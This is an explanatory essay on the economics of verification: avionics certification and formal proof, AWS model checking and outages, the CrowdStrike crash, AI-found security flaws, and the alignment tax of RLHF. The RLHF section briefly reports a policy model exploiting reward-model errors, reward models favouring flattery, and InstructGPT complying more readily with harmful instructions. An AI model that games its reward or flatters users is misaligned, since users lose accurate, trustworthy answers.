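Unlike a chip maker, an aircraft manufacturer can't decide entirely for itself how much checking to do. Regulators won't let an airliner carry passengers until the manufacturer has shown, among other things, that it checked the software thoroughly. Because the manufacturer must produce this evidence, a quicker method of producing it saves time even if it finds no more faults than the old one.

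### What the certification standard demands

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept a standard called DO-178 as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard assigns software to one of five levels based on what could happen if it failed. The levels range from A, where a failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

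Developers first write high-level requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They test the finished program against both, with normal and abnormal inputs. They must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

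Suppose a program should sound a horn when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low. Two tests satisfy Level B, one with both conditions true and one with both false. If the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass. Level A also requires a test with the gear up but the aircraft high, and another with the aircraft low but the gear down. Either would expose the mistake.

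*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. The 1992 version of the avionics software standard, DO-178B, allowed proof mainly as an addition to tests. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets manufacturers replace some of the tests with proof.

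Any saving from this change is relative to the tests that the manufacturer would otherwise have to do. A company that makes phone apps is not required to test every condition in every decision. It would compare the cost of a proof with the cost of whatever testing it chose to do, and the same proof might seem too expensive.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began replacing tests before the standard fully provided for it. According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, the company has used a method called unit proof since 2002. At first it had to persuade the certification authorities to accept this as an alternative. Unit proof has replaced some of the unit testing, in which engineers run each small function of a program separately, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It has three steps:

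1. An engineer writes a formal requirement for the function, stating what it may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool tries to prove that the function meets the requirement for every permitted input, and an engineer examines the results.

*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a function from a real Airbus program that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function reads a hardware register with a "busy" bit and an "error" bit. The formal requirement is that it reads the register exactly once, then returns "busy" if the busy bit is 1, "error" if only the error bit is 1, and "OK" if both are 0. The tool automatically proved that the code, about a dozen lines of C, meets this requirement.

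Structural coverage has no direct equivalent here, because a proof has no list of test inputs that might be too short. But coverage analysis also helps engineers notice missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. DO-333 therefore replaces it with four other duties:

- Engineers must show that they have verified every requirement, and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
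- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input. In the example, the three cases cover all four combinations of the two bits.
- They must check that each output depends only on the inputs that the design intended.
- They must look for code that no requirement explains. At Airbus, someone reads the source code to find parts that can never run.

Airbus still tests the assembled software on real hardware. Because the proofs concern C code, it also has to establish that the compiler preserved the code's meaning in the machine code. Souyris and colleagues point out that large software test campaigns also expose faults in a new aircraft's flight control computers, because Airbus usually develops the computers and their software at the same time. If proof replaces too many tests, engineers may discover those hardware faults later.

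### What the savings amounted to

Moy, Ledinot and colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra checks on the compiler's output. They attribute this particularly to maintenance, since the proof process reruns automatically when engineers change the program. They give no figure for Airbus. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

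Dassault-Aviation tried automated analysis on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Its control engineers had been spending about a month on each release arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not cause certain failures. Setting up the analysis also took about a month, so Dassault gained nothing on the first release but saved roughly one person-month on each later one. The analysis replaced human reasoning rather than tests, which Dassault had never used for this purpose.

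By 2018, Airbus engineers were less satisfied with the results of proof. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of software development costs and wrote that earlier proof techniques had only a limited effect on efficiency. Engineers still wrote most designs in informal language, so preparing the inputs for a proof tool took a lot of work. Airbus responded by writing the designs in formal languages, so that software could generate the inputs for proofs and much of the material for tests. It aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%.

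At that point, it was using the new process on two medium-sized projects and had no definite productivity measurements. Brahmi and colleagues said they had not met the 75% target but were very confident of a 50% productivity gain. Even if that gain halved the cost, the remaining cost would be twice what the target allowed.

A later Airbus presentation, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), reports that the process had become mandatory for all new avionics software that Airbus develops itself. About 60 developers had used it on three products, after 12 days of training each. They had proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest. About 10% of the functions needed extra hand-written statements about their loops, and 2.3% needed an engineer to help the tool finish a proof. The presentation lists keeping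 to schedule among the benefits, but also reports that some parts of the design took more effort and rework than expected. It gives no cost figure, so it does not show whether Airbus reached either 50% or 75%.

Nearly all of these results concern effort, not release dates. A new airliner's first delivery also depends on its engines, structure and flight tests, so reducing the effort of software verification brings that delivery forward only if the software would otherwise have delayed it. The saving is more likely to shorten the schedule for later updates, when the aircraft already exists and the change is to its software.

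### Lockheed's C-130J and the silent alarm bell

A more dramatic claim concerns the C-130J, a modernized version of the Hercules transport plane that Lockheed developed at its own expense in the 1990s. Lockheed wrote the software for the main mission computers in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. SPARK leaves out features that compilers may interpret differently, so a tool called the Examiner can reliably analyze a program from its source code.

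Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, quotes Lockheed as saying that certification testing cost "less than a fifth of the normal cost in industry". Lockheed also claimed four times the productivity of earlier comparable programs. Amey was a principal author of the Examiner and worked for Praxis Critical Systems, the company behind it. He does not name the projects Lockheed used for comparison or give their costs.

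To explain the saving, Amey uses a function that decides whether to ring an alarm bell in the cockpit. The bell should ring for a warning or a caution, but not for an advisory message. In outline, the faulty version does this:

```
if the message is a warning, bell becomes true
if the message is an advisory, bell becomes false
report the value of bell
```

The programmer forgot to handle cautions. For a caution, neither of the first two lines gives `bell` a value, so the function returns whatever was left in that piece of memory. The computer treats any value other than zero as true, and most leftover values are not zero, so the bell rings for nearly every caution, as it should. It stays silent only when the leftover value happens to be zero. A tester can therefore run the faulty path, meet the coverage requirement and still see the right answer.

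The Examiner follows every path through the function without running it, and checks that each variable has a value before the program uses it. On the caution path `bell` has no value, so the tool reports that the result may be undefined. This check is much narrower than a unit proof. If the programmer had set `bell` to false for cautions, every variable would have had a value and the check would have passed. To catch that mistake, an engineer would need a formal statement of when the bell should ring.

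The real fault occurred in a function with many more paths. Amey writes that a week of normal testing failed to find it, and that engineers found it in 20 minutes once they had converted the code to SPARK. The 20 minutes do not include the conversion. One hard-to-find fault is also weak evidence of the average time saved, although Lockheed reported gaining this kind of efficiency repeatedly.

Certification makes such faults especially expensive. In a paper included in Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, Croxford of Praxis and Sutton of Lockheed explain that regulators may require a team to recheck a whole software package after a repair, not just the part it changed. This requirement increases R, the time to recover from a failure in the earlier formula. Lockheed removed most faults before certification testing, so it usually had to run the expensive tests only once.

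Besides SPARK, Croxford and Sutton credit precise tables of requirements and a design that divided the software into many simple, independent functions. They say the software kept pace with the aircraft's schedule, whereas software often delays aerospace projects. According to Praxis Critical Systems, Lockheed did not originally use SPARK's ability to prove that code meets a full specification. The savings are therefore more direct evidence for early automatic checks combined with careful design than for complete proofs.

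### The British review

After the C-130J passed certification, the UK Ministry of Defence had another company, AeroSystems International, analyze its software again. According to Amey's summary, the reviewers found significant and potentially safety-critical errors in code that had already met Level A. The SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as the ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth as many as the C code. The reviewers found no statistically significant difference between the error rates of Level A and Level B software.

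*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), by Andy German of the defense research company QinetiQ, describes the ministry's experience with military aircraft more generally. It also reports no discernible difference between Levels A and B, but its gaps between languages are smaller. On average, analysts found one anomaly in every 250 lines of SPARK, every 40 lines of Ada and every 6 to 38 lines of C. SPARK was therefore about six times better than Ada, while Ada ranged from barely better than C to nearly seven times better. Only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

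These results may not be independent of the C-130J review. *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (Mentre, 2016) quotes Roderick Chapman, a developer of SPARK, who recommends German's article as a source of data on that aircraft. The languages are also hard to compare fairly because different subcontractors wrote different parts of the C-130J with different methods.

If Level A testing really leaves as many faults as Level B testing, some of the money that proof can save was buying little safety. However, German does not conclude that proof should replace everything else. He reports that independent engineers reading the code found about 60% of all anomalies. Full formal verification of existing code was the most rigorous method, but it covered only about five lines per person per day. He considers analysis cheapest when developers do it as they write the program, as Lockheed did.

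### Faults found for the effort spent

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) gives more detailed records from a British naval system. The system shows a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed the limits. Praxis wrote the software under a defense standard that required formal methods. Its engineers proved properties of the specification, for instance that it covered every case and did not contradict itself. They also proved that the safety-critical code met the specification.

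The project took 19 person-years. A seminar slide, *Fault Breakdown*, lists shares of faults and effort that agree with King and colleagues' statement that proof took 7% of the total. The last column divides the first share by the second and sets unit testing at 1:

| Check | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 10.2 |
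| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.9 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | 1.0 |

Proof about the specification took less than half a person-year and found slightly more faults than unit testing, which took nearly five. Proof had the advantage of coming first, when there were more faults to find, but two teams had already reviewed the specification. King and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, between the engineers working on the proofs and others who were writing system tests from the same specification at the same time, with similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the specification, and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think that proving something forces people to understand it more deeply. In several cases the mathematics was consistent,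 but the engineer noticed that it described the wrong behavior.

Proof of the code did less well, partly because much of the unit testing came before it. The engineers re-examined a few faults that unit tests had found and concluded that proof would have found them too. But proof could not have found the faults in two small but critical calculations, because the tools could not analyse rounding errors precisely.

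King and colleagues had not analyzed how serious the faults were, and they acknowledge that 330 faults from one project cannot be conclusive. Three of the four researchers worked for Praxis. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* also objects that finding the most faults is not the same as making a system most reliable. A rare overflow and an error in everyday use each count as one fault, but removing the second improves reliability far more.

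### The Boeing 737 MAX and the wrong requirement

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. They added that errors in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements. Such an error contributed to the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

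Boeing had given the aircraft a system called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor sent a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee identified faulty assumptions behind the design of MCAS. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize and counter an unwanted movement quickly, so relying on one sensor seemed acceptable and met the certification requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that such a failure would set off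 at the same time. An international panel of aviation authorities reported the same year that the certification documents did not assess MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

These findings concern what Boeing required the software to do, not mistakes in the code. Suppose the requirement was to lower the nose whenever the selected sensor reported too high an angle. A unit proof would have confirmed that the code did this for every possible reading, including false ones. More tests against the same requirement would have been just as misleading. A proof could have exposed the danger only if someone had also written a requirement about false readings.

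The same aircraft had another fault that verification could have caught. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional extra display. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the display software did not meet its requirement, and that its engineers had discovered this in 2017. The company had decided to leave the fix for a later update. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because a working alert might have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor before the fatal flight.

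Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never to move the tail further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls. Engineers could express these conditions formally and prove that the code satisfies them. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months.

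## Cloud infrastructure: changing critical code more often

Companies that run online services can undo most of their mistakes because their software runs on computers they control. When a new version causes problems, engineers can restore the previous one, often within minutes, which is called a rollback. They can also limit the damage with a staged rollout, installing the new version on a few machines, watching for errors, and extending it to larger groups only if those machines keep working properly. In the earlier time model, such a short R means that weeks of extra checking rarely save as much time as they take.

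Rolling back to an old version of the code does not restore data that the new version destroyed. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) explain in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* that their systems already had ways to detect bugs and recover from them, but that nothing could undo permanent damage to customers' data. When code could cause such damage, as with the S3 index, much of the benefit of better checking is that engineers are willing to change the code more often.

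### Catching faults that depend on timing

Many of the hardest faults in these systems are race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which separate programs happen to act. The following example is a simplified version of the fault behind a large AWS outage in October 2025. A service uses a numbered plan that lists the network addresses of its machines. Plan 4 is in use. Program A is about to install plan 5, and program B is about to install plan 9. Each program checks that its plan is newer than the one in use, then installs it. B also deletes old plans afterwards. Things can go wrong like this:

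1. A checks that plan 5 is newer than plan 4, then stalls.
2. B checks that plan 9 is newer than plan 4, and installs plan 9.
3. A resumes. It has already done its check, so it installs plan 5 over plan 9.
4. B deletes old plans, including plan 5, which is now in use.

Customers' computers can no longer find the service. A has two steps and B has three, so the steps can occur in ten orders. Six are harmless. In two of the other four, B deletes plan 5 while it is in use, and in the remaining two, A installs plan 5 after B has deleted it. A tester would see nothing wrong unless A happened to stall at a bad moment.

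In model checking, an engineer describes these steps in a precise language and states a rule, such as "the plan in use must always exist". A computer explores every possible order of the steps and prints any sequence that breaks the rule. If the engineer changes the design so that each program checks and installs in one indivisible step, only three orders remain, and all of them are safe. Real systems have far more possible orders. Three programs with ten steps each can interleave in about 5.5 trillion ways. Engineers therefore leave out detail to keep the model small, and the computer saves work by recognizing when different orders lead to the same situation.

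A model check covers the design, not the finished code. Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers usually ask how they know the code matches the verified design, and that the answer is "we don't."

Property-based testing works on the code itself. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, by Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, describes how Amazon applied it to ShardStore, a 45,000-line program that stores S3's data on individual machines. Engineers wrote a much simpler program that should give the same results, with a plain table of names and values in place of a complicated structure on disk. A computer then generates random sequences of operations, such as storing a value, crashing and deleting the value, and compares the two programs after each sequence. If the computer picked names purely at random from an enormous range, it would almost never pick one it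 had already stored, so the engineers steer it toward names already in use.

Bornholt and colleagues accepted weaker guarantees than a full proof would give so that their checks could run automatically and suit a team that releases a new version every week. A third of the engineers have written models or checks themselves.

Deterministic simulation runs every part of a system inside one simulator, which controls the timing, the order of messages and every random choice. A tester could make program A stall right after its check, then replay exactly the same sequence whenever someone changes the code. According to Brooker and Desai, this lets AWS test delays and failures around the time programmers build the code, instead of after they have assembled the whole system.

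### What Amazon reports

Amazon's clearest case of faster releases is the S3 index described at the start, which engineers began updating 1.5 to 4 times as often.

Three other cases concern code that engineers could make faster because they had a way to check it:

- **Authorization.** An engine decides whether to allow each request to AWS, more than 1.2 billion times a second. Engineers wrote a formal description of how the existing engine behaved, built a new one and proved that it did the same. They then removed redundant work, rerunning the proofs after every change. AWS reports that the new engine is 50% faster and that nobody noticed the switch.
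- **Encryption.** Engineers found ways to raise the throughput of RSA, a common encryption method, by up to 94% on one of Amazon's own processors, and proved the optimized code correct. Cook writes that such changes often used to need months of review, but he does not say how long they take now.
- **Databases.** To make a transaction permanent, the machines in Amazon's Aurora database have to exchange messages. By modeling this procedure, engineers found that they could cut the exchange from two network round trips to 1.5. If a round trip took two milliseconds, the wait would fall from four milliseconds to three.

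These three figures measure how fast the software runs, not how soon AWS released it. They are relevant to release speed only because engineers say they would not have dared to make such changes without these methods. A rewrite of a 15-year-old authorization engine might have run faster even without a proof. All four results come from Amazon employees, and none compares the team with a similar one that worked without these methods. A company is also more likely to write about its successes than about models that took months and found nothing.

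Newcombe and colleagues, also at Amazon, describe an engineer who had tested the replication design of DynamoDB, a large database service, and written informal proofs of it. He then learned TLA+, a language for model checking, and described the design in it within a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of 35 steps that could lose data, which reviews and tests had missed. He believed that the TLA+ work took less time than his informal proofs had, and that starting with it would probably have brought the launch forward. This is one of the few claims that such checking speeds up a first release, though it rests on one person's judgment.

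Another engineer modeled an S3 algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning the language and writing the model, and the tool then found the bug in seconds. The tool also showed that the bug could still occur by a different route despite the repair his team had already designed and reviewed. Without that result, the team might well have released the repair and had to start again.

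Proofs of finished code require specialists. Amazon Science describes a 2019 project in which one full-time verification engineer and two interns worked with the developers to verify 171 functions that other programs can call, in nine modules of a library. Even then, flaws can remain. AWS develops Firecracker, an open-source program for running virtual machines. Brooker and Desai report that AWS proved key properties of Firecracker's interface between a customer's virtual machine and the physical computer. Anthropic (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in the same interface among those that its AI models had found. Either the proofs did not cover the faulty code or one of their assumptions was wrong.

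### What surveys of software teams can show

The best-known outside evidence on release speed comes from DORA, a Google research program that surveys people who build software. Its annual reports have often described teams that release frequently and have few failures, which suggests that speed and stability can go together.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people, almost all of whom used AI at work. It distinguishes throughput (how quickly and often changes reach users) from instability (how often those changes fail and need repair). According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), heavier AI use was associated with lower throughput in the previous year's results and higher throughput in 2025, but with greater instability in both years.

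A team that writes code faster does not automatically check it faster. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify responded to the extra changes by reworking its tests, monitoring and rollback capacity.

Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI "improves throughput, but often at the cost of stability", but the survey does not establish that AI is the cause. Its estimates compare people with the same traits, environment and processes, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. A team under pressure to deliver might use more AI and also skip more tests, and the pressure would then explain part of the instability. Respondents also reported their own AI use and results. Like the survey of chip projects, DORA's was not designed to isolate the effect of checking.

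DORA's latest report, from May 2026, is a guide to calculating the return on AI tools. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report predicts that productivity will dip for one to three months before output rises, and that organizations without strong reviews will see more chaos. These predictions fit the idea that checking makes speed sustainable, but they don't test it.

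### Two failures that were hard to undo

In the real version of the race condition, three programs installed address plans for DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one of them was unusually slow on the night of October 19, 2025, and installed an old plan just before another program deleted it. The deletion removed the database's address in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. It also prevented any of the programs from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers could reach the database again by 2:40 a.m.

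Other services did not fully recover until the afternoon. Amazon's system for starting virtual machines had lost its registrations of the physical servers and tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. The messaging service Signal was among the services that failed for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

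A model check of the plan-installing programs could have exposed the race. AWS does not say whether anyone had done one, although Amazon's first big success with model checking was on this same database. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks, so the check might have taken one person less than a month. But nobody knew beforehand which component to examine. S3 alone has more than 300 small services, and at three weeks each, one engineer would need more than 17 years to model them all once.

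The same check would probably not have prevented the slow recovery, which came from overload, not a logic error. In 2014, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such behavior from a model. Brooker and Desai write that AWS now studies it with simulations, but that the tools are still at an early stage. After the outage, AWS promised a new test suite for the recovery process and switched off the plan-installing programs worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

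CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, lacked much simpler checks. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a file of new detection rules that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one type of rule, for which the software's definitions listed 21 pieces of information but the code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read an item that did not exist.

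CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, but a computer that keeps crashing can't reliably download a replacement, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. The number of machines online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

A check that the two counts matched would have exposed the error when CrowdStrike built the software. The company wrote that check on the day of the crash and was using it eight days later. On July 25, it added a check that an item exists before the software tries to read it. Its 12 automated test cases had all accepted anything in the 21st position, and it has since added tests that require a specific value in every position. These changes took days, though by then the engineers knew what to look for.

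CrowdStrike had also not released the file in stages. If 1% of the affected machines had received it first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Unlike the other checks, a staged rollout delays every update, including the good ones. New rules often respond to new attacks, so customers remain exposed while they wait. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages anyway and lets customers choose when to receive them.

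### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

AI has made some kinds of checking much cheaper, and repairs have not kept up. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they can look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people who look after the code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count on May 22, and the dashboard has since moved on:

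| Anthropic's count | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Still without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 repairs. Some of the gap is normal delay, since nobody could have repaired every flaw reported in late October by November 2.

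Possible flaws also wait for review before anyone reports them. By November, the models had flagged 37,966, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says the bottleneck is its human capacity to validate findings.

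VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a more critical count. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number marked "fixed" in its public ledger rose by 15, to 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck had warned would happen if findings waited too long and other people discovered the same flaws.

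VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, gives a less favorable count of repairs than Anthropic does. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. Even by that count, maintainers have repaired only about one in eight reported flaws.

To get around its own bottleneck, Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the maintainers to sort them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Rejecting false reports takes time away from repairs, so extra findings can delay important fixes.

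KIberblick also runs a small AI-assisted search, in which someone confirms each flaw and prepares evidence before notifying a maintainer. It reports that maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it found in 15 projects. That rate is much higher than Anthropic's, but at a tiny fraction of the volume, and KIberblick acknowledges that the confirmation step limits how many flaws it can report.

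## Alignment methods that also improve the product

Alignment training changes the product that people use, whereas Amazon's customers never see the proofs about its storage service. A chatbot that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell and may also be safer, so a developer might recover the cost of the training through sales even if the training doesn't prevent any rework.

### Taxes and windfalls

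Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, helped popularize the term "alignment tax". In a 2019 talk, he said one could either persuade developers to accept the tax or find methods that reduce it, at best to zero.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that the same properties that make a model aligned can make it more capable. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, has promoted a related idea, the "alignment windfall". This is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and to raise the company's profits within 3 to 12 months. A method that makes a model more capable could still cost too much to be a windfall, while one that leaves its abilities unchanged could be a windfall by attracting customers who value reliability.

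If some alignment methods also improve the product, competition could spread them without regulation. A developer that ignored a method its rivals were using to build better products would lose customers, whether or not it cared about safety. AE Studio's main example is training on human feedback, which all the leading developers adopted. AE Studio also compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from about $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. But it credits government policy with part of solar's success, so the comparison doesn't show that markets alone would have been enough. Elicit notes that a company that discovers a profitable method also has a reason to keep it secret, which could stop it from spreading.

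Both companies benefit if people accept the argument. AE Studio conducts neglected alignment research and wants governments to fund such work, and Elicit presents its own product as the best example of a windfall.

Customers seem to react badly to one kind of misalignment, a model's failure to understand what they want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's new model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that feedback has been mostly negative. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritize making its next models nicer to work with. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the argument that developers have a commercial reason to fix such problems. That reason has limits, since OpenAI released the model before fixing them.

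### How training on human feedback works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This doesn't teach it to be helpful. If someone asks such a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may continue with a list of similar requests, because lists like that occur in its training text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns it into something closer to an assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, used three steps:

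1. **Imitation.** People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. **Comparison.** The model writes several answers to the same request and a person ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. **Reinforcement.** The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

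The reward model turns rankings into numbers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores 2 points more than B, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

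In the third step, the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes by producing strange text that scores well but that nobody would like. To discourage this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each answer's score:

r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p_old is that probability just after the imitation step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so the score falls by 2.3β. A model that drifts far from its starting point therefore needs much higher scores to offset the penalty.

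The reward model learns only what people approve of, which may include flattery. This weakness is partly why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, using sample answers and output rankings from about 40 contractors. It then had contractors compare the two models, mostly on requests that its customers had submitted. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's instructions included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

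Some measures of safety improved too. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It also invented facts less often when summarizing a text or answering questions about one. But it did no better on two tests of social bias. The training had also made it better at following harmful instructions, so it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

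InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at four other tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions that required arithmetic with facts from a passage, choosing the most plausible end to a story, and translating French into English. OpenAI called these losses an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step reduced them without making the contractors like the answers less. After this change, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on the story endings but still trailed it on the other three tasks.

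The third step for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, not counting the contractors' and researchers' time. That was well worth it for a company selling a general assistant, though a company that wanted only translation might have been better off with the original GPT-3.

Anthropic reported in 2022 that the alignment tax depended on a model's size. In its experiments, RLHF made small models worse at many tasks, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that gave them no worked examples. Anthropic called these gains "alignment bonuses".

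### Ten papers offered as evidence

In 2025, AE Studio listed ten papers as evidence that alignment techniques can improve performance. They don't all measure both safety and usefulness.

*Aligner*, by Ji and colleagues, comes closest to showing that an alignment method can also improve the product. It uses a small extra model to rewrite a larger model's answers, and reports that the new answers were, on average across 11 models, more helpful and less harmful. A developer using this method would have to run a second model for every answer, which adds cost and delay.

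*Critique Fine-Tuning*, by Wang and colleagues, teaches a model to criticize flawed solutions instead of copying correct ones, and reports higher math scores. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee and colleagues have a model write many plans for trips and meetings, then combine and improve the best ones. Both papers measure usefulness. A model that plans trips better might also follow its users' wishes more closely, but neither paper tests whether its method makes a model less likely to deceive users or help with a crime.

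*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin and colleagues, is an odd choice for the list because it shows that a model with 3 billion parameters lost abilities it had learned earlier after RLHF. The researchers' best remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after the training. This gave a better tradeoff between alignment and ability than other methods did, but didn't eliminate the tradeoff.

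The list gives some evidence that one method can improve both alignment and the product, but more evidence that researchers use words such as "feedback" and "critique" for methods that mainly improve performance.

### When a useful method is not used for safety

Critics of the negative alignment tax claim argue that a developer can use the same method without the safety part. In RLHF, the developer decides whether the people ranking answers should favor those that are both helpful and harmless, or just helpful.

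Suppose a model is worth $10 million to its developer without RLHF. After training costs, it would be worth $30 million if trained to be helpful, and $28 million if trained to be both helpful and harmless, because some customers dislike the refusals. The safer version's alignment tax is minus $18 million compared with no RLHF, but plus $2 million compared with training for helpfulness alone. A developer interested only in profit would therefore use RLHF only to make the model helpful.

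The safer version of a product can be the more profitable one, because a chatbot that insults customers or helps with crimes can embarrass its developer and drive away business. But a paper that compares a trained model with an untrained one doesn't show whether the safer version earns as much as the most profitable version would.

AE Studio accepts much of this objection, agreeing that a method does not have an inherently negative tax if developers can easily remove the safety part. It hopes researchers will discover methods that developers can't use for the extra capability without also getting the safety. One suggestion, still only a research proposal, is to build AI systems whose own goals include other people's interests, since understanding those interests might also make the systems better at working with people.

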